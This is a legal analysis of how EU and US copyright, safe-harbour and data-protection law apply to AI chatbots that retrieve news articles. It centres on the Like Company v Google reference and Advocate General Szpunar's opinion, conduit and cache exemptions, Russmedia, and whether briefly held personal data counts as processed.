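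The company's main example is an article of 21 July 2023 on balatonkornyeke.hu, its portal for the Lake Balaton area. It reported that Kozsó, a well-known Hungarian singer, still hoped to bring dolphins to an aquarium beside the lake. Someone later asked the chatbot for a Hungarian summary of the article, naming the website and the plan. The reply described a pool on the Tihany peninsula, 25 metres long, 15 metres wide and 5 metres deep, which would hold 1,000 cubic metres of water, and said critics feared for the dolphins and the environment. Rijo quotes the opinion in the case as finding no basis for these statements in the article. The figures are also inconsistent, since a pool of those dimensions would hold 1,875 cubic metres.

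The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Summary of the request for a preliminary ruling* (2025) sets out the parties' arguments. Like Company argued that the reply proved that the chatbot had accessed the article. It said that a service may use at most the title of a press publication for free, and that whether an extract is "very short" should not depend on the length of the whole, because a small share of a long article can still be valuable. It had agreed to appear in search results, but said that this agreement did not cover longer displays of its content, for which Google had paid nothing.

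Google denied that the reply reproduced the article. It also denied that the reply made the article available to anyone new, because every internet user could already read the original. Google said that if the reply was a reproduction, the exemption for temporary copies and the mining exception both covered it. It also argued that the reply repeated only some of the article's facts and that the chatbot had invented most of the rest. It described the chatbot as a creative tool that has no fixed database of its own and collects data from Google's search database.

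Google's use of the temporary-copy exemption is weakest for the reply, and the exemption suits the copies inside the machine much better. A reply that stays in a user's saved chats is not temporary in any ordinary sense, and in *Infopaq I* a printout of eleven words was enough to rule out the exemption.

The Hungarian court asked four questions, two about training Gemini on press articles and two about its answers. It asked whether it matters that a chatbot merely predicts the next word, and whether the provider is the one reproducing an article when a user's instruction refers to it. Hong, who covered the March 2026 hearing for Courthouse News, reports that Judge Spineanu-Matei asked whether Google accepted that a model could reproduce memorised text. Google's lawyer conceded that nobody can completely rule this out but saw no evidence of it in this case. He said the model constructs text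 probabilistically and does not retrieve stored passages.

That account reasonably describes what a model does with its training, but it doesn't help much when a search tool has just put the article into the context window. The model still predicts one word at a time, but with the article in its context it can predict the article's own words very accurately. Wolters Kluwer's *Do AI models dream of dolphins in lake Balaton?*, a commentary on the reference, concludes that the summary almost certainly came from the site's live content and not from training. The invented pool shows that the model did not stick to its source, which makes it harder to tell how much of the article it had processed.

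### Advocate General Szpunar's opinion

In his opinion of 3 November 2026, Maciej Szpunar advised the Court not to answer the questions about training, because he found no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles and because training is not an "online use" of them. He added, for completeness, that the mining exception generally permits training on protected works.

He did consider retrieval an online use. The difference between training and retrieval fits the wording of Article 15, which concerns online services' use of publications online. A developer can train a model on stored files months before anyone asks it a question, whereas a retrieval service takes an article from the web while a reader waits and delivers the result over the internet.

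Szpunar took a similar view in another case two weeks later, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Opinion of the Advocate General at the Court* (2026), a press release on the Belgian dispute *Streamz*. He wrote that the press publishers' right does not apply when publishers themselves put their publications on an online service. But he regards a service's reuse of an article that the publisher has already put online as "an autonomous act" within the publisher's exclusive right. This answers Google's point that everyone could already read the article. The Court has held that a hyperlink to a freely accessible page reaches no "new public", but a link sends readers to the publisher's own page. In 2018 the Court refused to apply the same reasoning to a school website that had republished a freely available photograph.

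Calling retrieval an online use does not make it an infringement. The right protects only the way an article expresses the news, since its purpose is to protect the publisher's investment without giving it a monopoly on the news itself. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), the press release on the opinion, Szpunar would find a relevant reproduction in two situations:

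- The chatbot gained access to the article unlawfully, in particular by circumventing effective technical measures, such as a paywall, that restrict access or scraping.
- The answer recognisably reuses the article's form of expression, to such an extent that the user no longer needs to read the original.

The access test explains how Szpunar can treat the technical copies made during retrieval as sometimes legally relevant and sometimes not. If the system bypassed a paywall, the copy it made in doing so falls within the publisher's right, even if the answer contains only bare facts. If the page was open, copies that help the system state facts need no permission. The two exceptions that Google invoked set similar conditions, since the mining exception requires lawful access and the exemption for temporary copies requires a lawful use.

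Neither test depends on how long a copy lasts. A provider that holds a paywalled article for half a second is in no better position under the access test than one that holds it for a week, and a provider that deletes everything after answering can still infringe through the answer. Duration could still matter for a copy that has to qualify under the temporary-copy exemption, but the result under Szpunar's approach would mostly depend on how the system got the text and what it gave the user.

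Making an article available to the public is a separate act from reproducing it, and a single answer to a single user would not normally reach a public. Szpunar therefore considers that a chatbot generally infringes this part of the right when the article's form of expression is systematically recognisable, to the same extent, in its answers to questions about that article. A publisher would need more than one screenshot to prove this, probably answers to a set of test questions repeated over time, because the same question can produce different answers on different days.

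A remaining question is whether the provider or the user is responsible. In the United States, the Cablevision ruling attributed recordings to the customers who requested them, and an AI company might hope for the same treatment when a user asks for a particular article. Szpunar would hold the chatbot's provider responsible if such uses are inherent in its business model, or if it has not taken appropriate measures to counter them credibly and effectively. A provider could therefore be responsible for copying that it neither chose nor wanted. Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, writes that Szpunar's opinion does not specify which measures would be appropriate, and suggests instructions against quoting, limits on the length of copied passages and automatic comparison of the answer with the original.

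Google also argued that publishers who leave their articles open implicitly agree to their use by chatbots. Szpunar rejected this argument, according to *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes* (Schrepel, 2026). Google's bots collect pages for both its search engine and its chatbot, so a publisher that blocks them may lose its place in search results. A publisher's decision to leave its articles open is therefore poor evidence of consent.

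The opinion is a defeat for Google on the principle, because Google had denied that the right applied to such answers at all. But the result is better for Google than headlines such as Reuters' *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (2026) suggested. Szpunar thought that the dolphin summary probably did not meet his test, and Schrepel records that he also thought Google seemed to have appropriate measures in place. Like Company's site had no paywall to circumvent, and the summary seems to have reused little of the article's wording.

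The more invented material a chatbot's summary contains, the less it resembles the article and the weaker the publisher's claim against the provider under the press publishers' right becomes, even though readers may believe that the newspaper reported something it did not. That right was never meant to deal with misattribution, so a publisher with that complaint would have to rely on other law, such as trade mark or unfair competition law.

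An Advocate General's opinion does not bind the Court, although the judges often follow it. They began deliberating after he delivered it, with no date set for the judgment. Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs*, a timeline of the case, lists the opinion as its latest entry and the case as under deliberation. The Court's ruling will only interpret EU law, and the Hungarian court will then have to apply that interpretation to the dolphin summary.

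### The dispute over summaries

Academic commentators had disagreed about the case well before the opinion. The European Copyright Society, a group of copyright scholars that says it receives no stakeholder funding, urged the Court to be cautious because the facts were so unclear. In its *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling*, it warned that an ambiguous description of a fast-moving technology could deprive society of some of the benefits of AI. It also feared an economy in which every use needs a licence. If the Court accepted the case, the Society wanted it to consider reproduction and communication to the public together, and to explain clearly how retrieval differs from training.

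Szpunar addressed part of this. He considered how vague the Hungarian court's request was but found the request admissible overall, and he distinguished training from retrieval. He had to presume that Gemini had used Like Company's articles. The Society's worry therefore still has some force, because a rule for every chatbot in the EU may rest on one reply, which contains more invention than reporting and came from a product Google has since changed many times.

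Bonadio and Guadamuz (2026) defend chatbots more directly in *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*, a Google-funded study. They argue that summaries produced by retrieval fall outside Article 15 if they paraphrase content within the limit of "very short extracts". Szpunar did not find the use in this case "manifestly free" under that article, and he thought that paraphrasing alone does not put an answer beyond the law. Both would allow a two-sentence paraphrase, but they disagree about longer answers that use different words while keeping the news article's structure, selection of details and way of telling the story. Szpunar has the better argument on that point, because copyright has long protected more than exact wording, and a language model could very easily avoid a rule limited to exact wording.

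In *An end to the input-output dichotomy in AI copyright?*, Guadamuz (2026) objected after the hearing to a line of questioning by Szpunar. Guadamuz treats what goes into a system and what comes out as separate acts, and compares retrieval with a live search. The opinion that followed largely keeps the two apart, applying the access test to the input and the expression test to the output. Both still bear on the provider's liability, however, because an infringing answer counts against the company whether or not it read the page lawfully.

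By contrast, *Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law* (2025) argues that distributing AI-generated answers may amount to communication to the public, especially when anyone can use the interface. Szpunar accepts this only when the answers systematically reuse expression. The difference matters most for publishers like Like Company, whose short items contain little distinctive expression.

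Another difficulty is that the expression test combines copying a publisher's expression with replacing the original article, and either can happen without the other. A reader who asks whether the singer still wants his dolphins needs only a fact, and one sentence can replace the article completely without reusing any of its expression. A reader of a long profile may still want the original after seeing three paragraphs of it copied word for word. Under Szpunar's test the one-sentence answer needs no permission, and the copied paragraphs may not need it either if the test really requires that the original has become unnecessary. Publishers lose readers in both cases, and may lose more to the one-sentence answer. Szpunar accepts that loss because the alternative is a right over facts. His critics can fairly ask whether his test then does much for the investment that the right exists to protect.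 Szpunar thinks publishers can protect it by blocking scraping and bargaining for payment. Schrepel disagrees, arguing that few publishers could manage without appearing in Google's search results.

### The American approach

The United States has no press publishers' right, so a newspaper there has to rely on ordinary copyright. The newspaper must show that the system copied protected expression, and the provider will then usually plead fair use.

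The US Copyright Office concluded in the third part of its report on AI, released in a pre-publication version in May 2025, that retrieval involves reproduction both when a developer copies works into a database for later searching and when a system copies material at the moment of answering. On fair use, the Office thought retrieval is less likely to be transformative when it is used to produce summaries or abridged versions of the retrieved works, such as news articles, than when it leads users to links. The report does not bind courts, and it does not exempt short-lived copies, which is consistent with the Office's older view of copies in RAM.

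Two older cases from New York show why publishers think they can win on fair use. In 2013 a federal judge ruled for the Associated Press against Meltwater, the monitoring company whose customers won in Europe a year later. Meltwater sent its American clients extracts from news articles, and the judge held that this was not fair use because it competed with services that paid for licences. In 2018 the Second Circuit ruled against TVEyes, which recorded television channels around the clock and let clients search for and watch clips of up to ten minutes. The court accepted that the service was somewhat transformative but found that it had taken a market that belonged to Fox News, the broadcaster that sued. TVEyes lost even though it deleted its recordings after 32 days.

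Neither service wrote summaries in its own words, so the newer AI cases have had to consider how closely a summary resembles the original. In *Advance Local Media v. Cohere*, news publishers sued the AI company Cohere in February 2025, alleging that its system, which can retrieve articles from the web, delivered full copies, long extracts and summaries that substituted for the originals. Cohere asked the judge to dismiss the claim over the summaries, arguing that they conveyed only facts. Judge Colleen McMahon refused in November 2025, finding it plausible that some of the summaries followed the articles' expression closely enough to infringe. Earlier that year, another judge in the same court had dismissed a similar claim by the Center for Investigative Reporting against OpenAI and Microsoft because the bulleted summaries at issue differed too much from its articles.

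Together, the two rulings draw a line close to Szpunar's. A list of facts is safe, but a retelling that keeps the article's style and structure may not be. American courts draw that line by asking whether the texts are substantially similar. They consider whether the summary substitutes for the original only later, when assessing market harm under fair use. The ruling against Cohere came at an early stage, when the judge had to assume that the publishers' allegations were true, so it does not decide whether Cohere infringed.

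Perplexity has faced the most suits over retrieval itself, because its main business is answering questions from web pages. Dow Jones and the *New York Post* sued it in October 2024, and in August 2025 the court refused to dismiss or transfer the case. Encyclopaedia Britannica sued in September 2025, and the *New York Times* and the *Chicago Tribune* in December. The publishers object to both the copies Perplexity collects for its index and the answers it builds from them. By the end of 2025, no court had ruled on fair use in any of these suits.

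None of the rulings described here depended on how briefly a copy lasted. American defendants have an argument from duration, because the Second Circuit held that data in a buffer for 1.2 seconds are not fixed, and its precedents bind the New York judges hearing the Cohere and Perplexity cases. This narrow argument could cover a page that a system reads and discards within a second or so. But generating a long answer keeps the article in working memory for longer, and a prompt cache may hold the numbers computed from it for an hour. The argument does not cover an index, or an answer that copies the article and stays in the user's chat history, and a publisher can sue over those copies alone.

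### The article about the doctor

The newspaper has a weak claim under Szpunar's test if its article is open to everyone and the assistant reports that a former patient has complained about the doctor, that the regulator is investigating, and that the doctor denies it. The assistant has gained access lawfully and passed on facts. Comparing those facts with the relative's email helps the provider a little more, because it makes the answer less like the article. An American court would probably find no substantial similarity between the answer and the article, although the newspaper could still sue over copies in an index.

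The outcome can depend on what the user asks for, even if the system reads the page in the same way. Suppose the user asks the assistant to retell the article in full because the newspaper's site is slow. The answer opens with the same scene in the waiting room, keeps the reporter's order of events and quotes the same three patients. The working copies last as long as before, but the reader now has no reason to visit the newspaper. If other users who ask about the doctor get similar retellings, the provider may also be making the article available to the public, and it would be responsible unless it had taken credible steps to prevent this.

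Suppose instead that the article is behind a paywall and the assistant gets around it. On Szpunar's view, even the short factual answer then depends on a copy that infringes the publisher's right. The case is less clear if the newspaper's site only uses the standard robots.txt file to tell bots to stay away. Cornelißen reports that Szpunar accepts this file as a valid way to opt out of mining for AI training. Ignoring it may still not count as circumventing an effective technical measure, because the file does not block bots.

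The journalist may have a separate copyright claim, which Like Company did not make. In *Infopaq I*, the Court held that eleven words could be enough if they were original, and it did not ask whether anyone still needed the article. Copying one original sentence might therefore infringe the journalist's copyright without infringing the publisher's right. Copyright also lasts far longer. If the article about the doctor is three years old, the press publishers' right may already have expired, and the newspaper would have to rely on any copyright the journalist had transferred to it.

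The relative's email is not a press publication, so Article 15 does not apply to it. The email is unpublished, and copyright might protect it if it is original enough. But the user received it lawfully, and an assistant that picks out a date or a diagnosis takes only facts. Copyright therefore gives the relative little control over what the assistant does with the email, which is the most sensitive text in the example.

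## Do the rules that protect internet conduits and caches cover AI systems?

A provider whose system infringes a publisher's right may still avoid damages if a safe harbour covers the activity. The first safe harbours protected companies that carry other people's material across the internet or store it briefly on the way. An AI company could argue that its assistant does the same when it brings a newspaper article to a user and then discards it.

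### Why legislators protected carriers

In the mid-1990s Dennis Erlich, a former Scientology minister who had become a critic of the church, posted parts of its founder's writings to Usenet, a worldwide network of discussion groups. Erlich connected through a bulletin board that Thomas Klemesrud ran from home for about 500 paying users, and Klemesrud connected through Netcom, a large internet access provider. Software copied every message automatically. Messages stayed on Klemesrud's computer for three days and on Netcom's for eleven, and computers across Usenet made their own copies within hours. The copyright owners complained to Netcom, then sued after it replied that it could not shut out Erlich without shutting out all of Klemesrud's users.

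In *Religious Technology Center v. Netcom On-Line Communication Services Inc* (Whyte, 1995), Judge Ronald Whyte of the federal court in northern California followed the MAI decision on copies in RAM and accepted that Netcom's computers held copies. But he compared Netcom to the owner of a copying machine who lets the public use it, and held that direct infringement needs "some element of volition or causation". Otherwise every Usenet computer that passed on Erlich's messages would infringe. He thought it especially inappropriate to hold a service liable if it acts like a conduit and keeps no archive for more than a short time. Netcom had ignored a warning, however, so it could still be liable for contributing to Erlich's infringement, and Whyte left that question for trial.

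Congress wrote similar protection into section 512 of the Copyright Act in 1998. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Safe Harbor for Online Service Providers Under Section 512(c)*, Congress feared that crippling liability would stifle investment in the internet. The EU followed in 2000 with its E-Commerce Directive. Article 12 protected a "mere conduit", Article 13 caching, and Article 14 hosting, which means storing material for users. The Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied in full since February 2024, moved these rules to its Articles 4, 5 and 6 with few changes. Section 512 covers only copyright, but the EU rules also cover other unlawful content, such as defamation.

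### The conditions for a conduit and a cache

The American and European conditions are close enough to set out together.

| Question | Conduit | Cache |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts the transmission? | Someone other than the provider | Someone else puts the material online, and another person requests it |
| Who selects the material? | Not the provider | No separate condition, but the storage must be automatic |
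| Who selects the recipients? | Not the provider, except by responding automatically to a request | Later users, by requesting the same material |
| May the provider alter it? | No | No |
| How long may a copy last? | As long as the transmission reasonably needs | Temporarily, with no fixed limit |
| Must the provider follow the source's rules? | No | Yes: rules on updating and on access, such as a password or fee. It must also not interfere with standard tools that measure use, and must remove copies in certain cases after the source has done so |

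A provider has to meet every condition in a column. In the United States, the provider bears the burden of proof, according to the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *Limitation on Liability for Transitory Digital Network Communications*. The American conduit rule also narrowly defines who can use it. The U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights* defines a conduit as a provider that transmits "material of the user's choosing" between points that the user specifies. A court can still order a protected provider to take limited steps, such as closing an infringer's account.

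*McFadden v Sony Music* (2016) is a simple conduit case. McFadden ran a lighting and sound equipment business near Munich and offered Wi-Fi without a password, partly to attract customers. Someone used the network to offer a musical work for download, and Sony sought damages. That user determined what was sent and to whom, and the network passed it on unchanged. The Court of Justice held that McFadden could be a mere conduit even though he had no contract with the user and charged nothing for the connection. National courts could not add further conditions, such as hosts' duty to act once they learn of unlawful material. Sony could not get damages for the user's infringement, but a court could order McFadden to protect the network with a password and make users identify themselves to get it.

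The cache rule helped Google in *Field v. Google* (2006), in a federal court in Nevada. Blake Field, a lawyer, had posted 51 of his writings on his website. Google's search results carried a "Cached" link that opened Google's stored copy of each page, and Field sued for $2.55 million in damages. He knew that a short instruction in the page's code would have removed the link, but he left it out. Google won on several grounds, including fair use and the permission implied by Field's conduct. The court also held that the cache safe harbour applied and that copies kept for 14 to 20 days were temporary. Field objected that nobody else had asked for his pages when Google copied them. The court answered that Google's crawler, the program that collects pages for its index, had requested them and counted as a person other than Field.

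That last step is generous to Google. The statute seems to describe a user who requests a page and a provider that keeps a copy for the next user. If the provider's own crawler can be the first user, almost any program that collects web pages meets this condition. *Field* is a trial court ruling, so other courts need not follow it. The facts also favoured Google, because it showed readers the stored page itself, mainly for when they could not reach the original.

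The most recent European ruling on carriers concerns virtual private networks (VPNs), which route a user's traffic through another location. Anne Frank's manuscripts are out of copyright in Belgium, but parts remain protected in the Netherlands until 2037. A Dutch foundation and its partners published a scholarly edition online and blocked visitors from countries where copyright still applied. The Anne Frank Fund, which holds the copyright, objected that Dutch readers could get round the block with a VPN. On 9 July 2026, the Court of Justice of the European Union accepted a state-of-the-art block even though a VPN can defeat it, according to the court's summary, *Copyright in the European Union and geo-blocking* (2026). If the block is ineffective, the publisher, not the VPN provider, is responsible for the infringing communication.

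In *CJEU rules on geo-blocking and VPN use in Anne Frank copyright case* (2026), De Brauw, the law firm that acted for the publishers, quotes the Court's reasoning that a VPN provider is "not itself intervening" to give people access to protected works, even if it knows its service may help them reach those works. The Court was interpreting the right of communication to the public, not applying the conduit exemption, although Wolf Theiss' *Anne Frank Fonds” (CJEU Case C-788/24)* calls the ruling and the exemption consistent. Jenkins (2026) reported in *‘You can’t always get what you want’ from a borderless VPN-driven internet* that Advocate General Athanasios Rantos had paid particular attention to VPNs that encourage unlawful access. Wolf Theiss notes that the Court did not expressly adopt his distinction, but still advises VPN companies to be careful about how they advertise.

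### Three AI systems under the same conditions

Suppose a user asks for news about the doctor from the earlier example. The system might search the web at that moment, look in an index the provider built beforehand, or send an agent to browse.

| Condition | Live retrieval | Search or vector index | Browsing agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone else starts it | Usually met, because the user asks | Not met for a conduit, because the operator collects pages in advance. *Field* would accept this for a cache | Met at the start, doubtful for later steps the user did not ask for |
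| Provider does not select the material | Met only if the user names the page | Not met | Met only if the user names each page |
| Provider does not select the recipients | Met | Met | Usually met, doubtful if the agent chooses whom to message |
| No alteration | Not met if the system writes a summary | Not met if passages feed an answer | Not met if the agent reports in its own words |
| Short storage | Perhaps met in working memory, not in saved chats | Not met for a conduit, possible for a cache that the operator refreshes often | Perhaps met for pages, not for saved notes |
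| Source's rules (cache only) | Depends on paywalls and on the age of any stored copy | Depends on updating, paywalls and visitor counting | Depends on paywalls and logins |

Selection is a problem in all three systems. The user in the example asks a question, and the provider's software writes the search terms, ranks the results and decides which passages go into the context window. An American provider can argue that an automatic choice is not a selection "by the service provider", and the courts in *Netcom* and *Field* both gave weight to automation. The argument is harder in the EU after a judgment of 16 June 2026 on Coyote, a French driving-assistance service that passes on its users' reports of roadside checks. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that an operator controls information if its algorithm determines how, in what order and under what conditions the service rebroadcasts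 it. Such an operator loses the exemption for hosts (*Information society services*, 2026).

An operator can lose the exemption without knowing what the information says. *Derogations from the principle of supervision in the home Member State* (García Vidal, 2026), an analysis for a Spanish law firm, describes control and knowledge as alternative grounds for losing it, and says that merely categorising or indexing information to make it more accessible does not amount to control. An AI provider could argue that finding the closest passages is only indexing. That may describe a vector index, but it fits less well when the system also selects three passages out of fifty to shape the answer and leaves out the rest. The judgment discussed in the analysis concerned hosting, so applying it to conduits is an inference, but one that seems sound because the conduit rule expressly prohibits selection.

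The cache conditions also depend on purpose. A cache in the legal sense stores a page to deliver it to later users who ask for it. An AI provider's prompt cache serves only the model, and nobody receives the article from it. An index built to answer questions has a similar problem, since its users ask about the doctor and may never request the newspaper's page. The index may also prevent the newspaper from counting readers, and the American rule requires a cache not to interfere with technology that reports use back to the source, if that technology meets certain standards.

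Alteration is less of a problem for the early stages of processing than for the answer. The EU rules allow technical changes that leave the information intact, and turning text into tokens is plausibly one of them because software can reverse it. Removing menus and advertisements is more doubtful. A summary replaces the newspaper's text with a new one written by the provider's system, and the DSA's preamble excludes information that comes from the provider itself. In the Like Company case, the chatbot invented a dolphin pool with measurements that no third party had supplied, so Google could not have been a mere carrier of someone else's content. Verfassungsblog (2026) argues more generally that generative AI fits the DSA's liability rules badly because they assume third-party content.

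A provider may still get protection for part of what it does. Each safe harbour in the U.S. Code applies separately, and section 512(d) covers search tools that refer or link users to infringing material. The provider must not know of the infringement, must remove links after proper notice, and must not profit directly from infringing activity that it can control. If an assistant's answer includes a link to a pirated copy of the article, this rule could cover the link but not the text the assistant generated. A provider that fails to qualify is not automatically liable. Section 512(l) preserves its other defences, so it can still plead fair use or argue that it made no infringing copy, and the newspaper still has to prove its claim.

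### An agent as the user's own tool

AI companies have a better argument if they compare an agent to a web browser. People don't normally treat a browser's developer as the publisher of the pages users open. Browsers also change what they display. A reading mode removes menus, an extension blocks advertisements and a translator replaces every sentence. If users may do this, the argument goes, they may also have software open a page and pick out what they need. The provider then needs no safe harbour, because the user does the copying. Whyte's copying machine analogy supports this view, and so does the Cablevision ruling, which attributed recordings to the customers who ordered them. The court in *Field* likewise held that Google did not make the copy a user received by clicking a cached link.

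The comparison is strongest when the agent runs on the user's own computer, since its developer then carries and stores nothing. It is also fairly strong for an agent on the provider's servers if the user names one page and asks for its text. It weakens as the system makes more choices. Whyte relied on the fact that Netcom's software copied everything "automatically and uniformly". An agent does not treat material uniformly when it reads the article about the doctor, ignores five other reports and follows a link to the regulator's register.

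One reply is that the user delegated the choice of material to the AI agent, as a person might send a research assistant to a library. But an assistant who copies books there is personally responsible for the copying, and the Cablevision court distinguished Cablevision's automatic recorder from a shop whose employees make copies on request. An agent is as automatic as the recorder but chooses material much as an employee would, and neither Whyte nor the Cablevision court had to consider such a machine.

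European law offers less support for comparing an AI agent to a browser. A VPN provider escaped responsibility because it did not intervene to give users the work, whereas an agent's provider fetches the text and delivers some version of it. Under Szpunar's opinion in *Like Company*, a chatbot's provider can also be responsible for an answer that a user requested. The browser comparison also fits an agent's reading better than its writing. The closest browser feature to that writing is a translator, but a translator follows a text that the user chose, and publishing a translation normally requires the author's permission.

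### The European Commission's position on ChatGPT

In the main official decision on chatbots under the DSA, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. OpenAI had declared 159.1 million average monthly users in the EU for this purpose, above the threshold of 45 million, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). The Commission described ChatGPT as a "hybrid service" because it responds to users' prompts "including by searching the web". OpenAI has until the end of December 2026 to comply with extra duties, including assessing and reducing systemic risks, undergoing independent audits and giving researchers access to data.

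*What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) reports that the designation covers ChatGPT's search function, while the status of the chat function remains open. Vermeulen and Lemoine, who work for a technology policy consultancy, argue that the chat function may count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess anyway. The DSA treats search engines as intermediary services and recognises only conduits, caches and hosts as intermediaries, so the Commission's decision implies that ChatGPT's search function is one of the three. The Commission did not specify which one in its published reasoning, a single paragraph, and scholars already disagreed about where ordinary search engines belong.

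Being an intermediary is only the first requirement for an exemption, so ChatGPT's designation as a search engine does not protect its answers. The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine* claims that designation as a platform would have given OpenAI a liability shield, but this overstates the effect of the label. The exemption for hosts covers information that users supply, such as a custom chatbot that someone publishes through ChatGPT, and it would apply only if its own conditions were met, whichever designation ChatGPT had.

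### Russmedia and the limits of a safe harbour

Even a provider that met every condition for a conduit would be protected only against liability for other people's content, and could still owe data protection duties of its own. The Court of Justice made this clear in *Russmedia* (C-492/23), decided on 2 December 2025.

Russmedia Digital runs publi24.ro, a Romanian classified advertising website. On 1 August 2018 an unidentified person posted an advertisement there that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services, with her photographs and telephone number. She complained, and Russmedia removed the advertisement within an hour, but other websites had already copied it. A court in Cluj-Napoca awarded her €7,000. A higher court reversed the award, finding that Russmedia was only a host, and the Court of Appeal then referred the case to the Court of Justice.

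Under the hosting rules alone, removal within an hour would have been a good defence. The Court instead asked whether Russmedia was a controller under the GDPR. According to *Image Rights and False Claims, Data Protection and Intermediary Immunity* (Woods, 2025), the Court found that Russmedia was a controller jointly with the advertiser because its terms let it copy, modify and pass on advertisements for its own purposes, it set the parameters for distributing them, and it accepted anonymous posts. The claim about the woman's sex life was also sensitive data, even though it was false.

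The duties that followed were much heavier than prompt removal. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Data protection* (2025), a marketplace must identify advertisements containing sensitive data before publishing them and check whether the advertiser is the person described. If the advertiser is someone else, the marketplace must refuse publication unless the person described has explicitly consented or another GDPR exception applies. It must also take security measures against other sites unlawfully copying such advertisements.

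Russmedia could not rely on the hosting exemption to avoid its GDPR duties. The E-Commerce Directive did not apply to matters covered by data protection law, so the Court held that the directive's exemptions could not interfere with the GDPR. A clause in the GDPR preserves the directive's liability rules, but the Court did not let a controller use that clause to escape the GDPR's obligations.

The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) reads the ruling as applying to Articles 12 to 14 of the directive, which cover conduits, caches and hosts, and to the provisions that replaced them in the DSA. Woods is more cautious, because the DSA does not repeat the directive's exclusion and instead applies without prejudice to the GDPR. That wording makes a different result unlikely, though the Court has yet to rule on it. The judgment does not bind British courts, and Woods notes that an older Northern Irish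 case suggested that the directive's exemptions could apply to data protection claims.

*In Russmedia Ruling, the GDPR Displaces Europe's Rules for Online Speech* (Keller, 2026) criticises the judgment more strongly. Keller, a Stanford scholar and former Google lawyer, argues that platforms will remove lawful speech to avoid risk and that small companies will struggle with the cost. EU law prohibits general monitoring of users' content, yet Russmedia probably has to screen every advertisement to find the sensitive ones. The Court said this was not general monitoring but did not explain why. Keller also points out that Russmedia filed no brief with the Court, which may have left some of these problems unexplored. These are good reasons to limit the duty to screen, but weaker ones for exempting a controller from the GDPR altogether.

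An AI provider does not automatically have Russmedia's duties, including the checks before publication, because the marketplace published its advertisement to anyone on the internet, while an assistant normally gives its answer to one person. Search is a closer precedent. In 2014 the Court held that Google was a controller of the personal data its search engine indexed from public websites, which is why people can ask it to remove certain results for their names. Keller reports that such requests have covered nearly 7 million pages and that Google considered 3.2 million of them invalid.

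If the newspaper article falsely accuses the doctor and an AI system passes it on word for word, a conduit exemption might protect the provider against a defamation claim. The doctor could still complain to a data protection authority about how the provider handled the accusation, if the provider acted as a controller. The relative whose email describes an illness could do the same, even though the email never appeared on a website.

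## Does personal data count as processed if it is deleted at once?

The doctor and the relative can complain under data protection law only if the AI provider processed their personal data. The provider might argue that it did not, because its system held the article and the email for a few seconds, no employee read them, and the memory has since been overwritten. Police forces and companies have made this argument several times, usually to defend machines that scan people and then discard the scan.

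### A definition with no minimum duration

Article 4(2) of the GDPR defines processing as "any operation or set of operations which is performed on personal data", whether or not by automated means. Storage is only one of its examples, alongside consultation, use and erasure, and the words "such as" show that the list is open. A company that deletes personal data at once has therefore still processed it, because erasure is a listed operation.

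Under Article 2(1), the GDPR covers all processing of personal data that is wholly or partly automated, but it covers manual processing only if the data form part of a filing system or are meant to. Whether the data are kept therefore matters only for manual processing. The GDPR probably does not apply to a receptionist who glances at a visitor's medical certificate and hands it back, but it does apply to a computer that reads the same certificate, even if the computer stores nothing. None of the four exclusions in Article 2(2) depends on how long the data are kept.

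In *RK v Ministerstvo zdravotnictví* (2023), the Court of Justice applied these articles to an app that displayed personal data without storing it or sending it anywhere. From January 2022 the Czech health ministry required people to show vaccination, recovery from Covid-19 or, in some cases, a negative test to enter certain venues and events. Organisers had to check visitors' certificates with the ministry's app, čTečka. The app read a QR code through the phone's camera and showed the holder's name, date of birth and whether the certificate was valid. It showed the rest, including the make of vaccine, at the press of a button. When RK asked the Czech Supreme Administrative Court to annul the measure, that court doubted whether converting a code and displaying its contents was processing, because it saw no risk that anyone would misuse the data.

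The Court of Justice evidently found the question easy, since three judges decided it without an Advocate General's opinion. They read the GDPR's phrase "any operation" broadly. The app let the person at the door consult and use the data. It also assessed each visitor automatically by comparing their Covid certificate with the health rules and showing a green or red mark. The judges found support in the EU regulation on Covid certificates, which already stated that the GDPR applied.

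Article 4(2) covers automated operations and does not require a human reader. An AI provider could still point out that somebody at the door looked at the phone while nobody looks at a model's context window, but the distinction is weak for that reason.

### Why the German court changed its mind

A similar question arises in German constitutional law when the state handles personal data. The right to informational self-determination protects people when others collect and use information about them. A state measure that interferes with this right needs a precise statute and a proportionate reason. If a court finds no interference, the state doesn't have to show either.

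In 2008 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down statutes that let police in Hesse and Schleswig-Holstein scan passing number plates and compare them with lists of wanted vehicles, because it found the statutes vague and disproportionate. According to the court's press release, *Statutory regulations in Hesse and Schleswig-Holstein on automatic number plate recognition void* (2008), a scan does not interfere with anyone's rights if the comparison is prompt and finds no match, and if the law and the technology ensure that the data stay anonymous and are deleted at once without trace. The court reasoned that the danger to a driver begins when the police have a stored record that they can evaluate.

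A man with homes in Bavaria and Austria later asked the courts to stop the Bavarian police from scanning his plates. The police system covertly recorded each plate with the place, date, time and direction of travel, and automatically deleted the data if it found no match. If the software misread a plate and reported a false match, an officer checked the image and deleted the entry by hand. The Federal Administrative Court dismissed his case. It held that neither a scan without a match nor a false match was an interference, and a true match was impossible because his plate was not in any police file. The court therefore never considered whether the Bavarian statute was constitutional, and its approach left drivers whose plates were in police files best placed to challenge the scanning.

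The Federal Constitutional Court's *Automatic number plate recognition II* (2018) expressly abandoned the 2008 view, by five votes to two. The judges kept an exception for personal data that a system picks up incidentally, for purely technical reasons, and deletes immediately and anonymously, provided the authorities have no interest in the data. But they no longer thought that number plates fell within it. The police scan every car to learn whether it is on the list, and they cannot find the listed cars without scanning the rest. The authorities therefore have an interest in each plate when it is scanned, even if that interest ends a second later.

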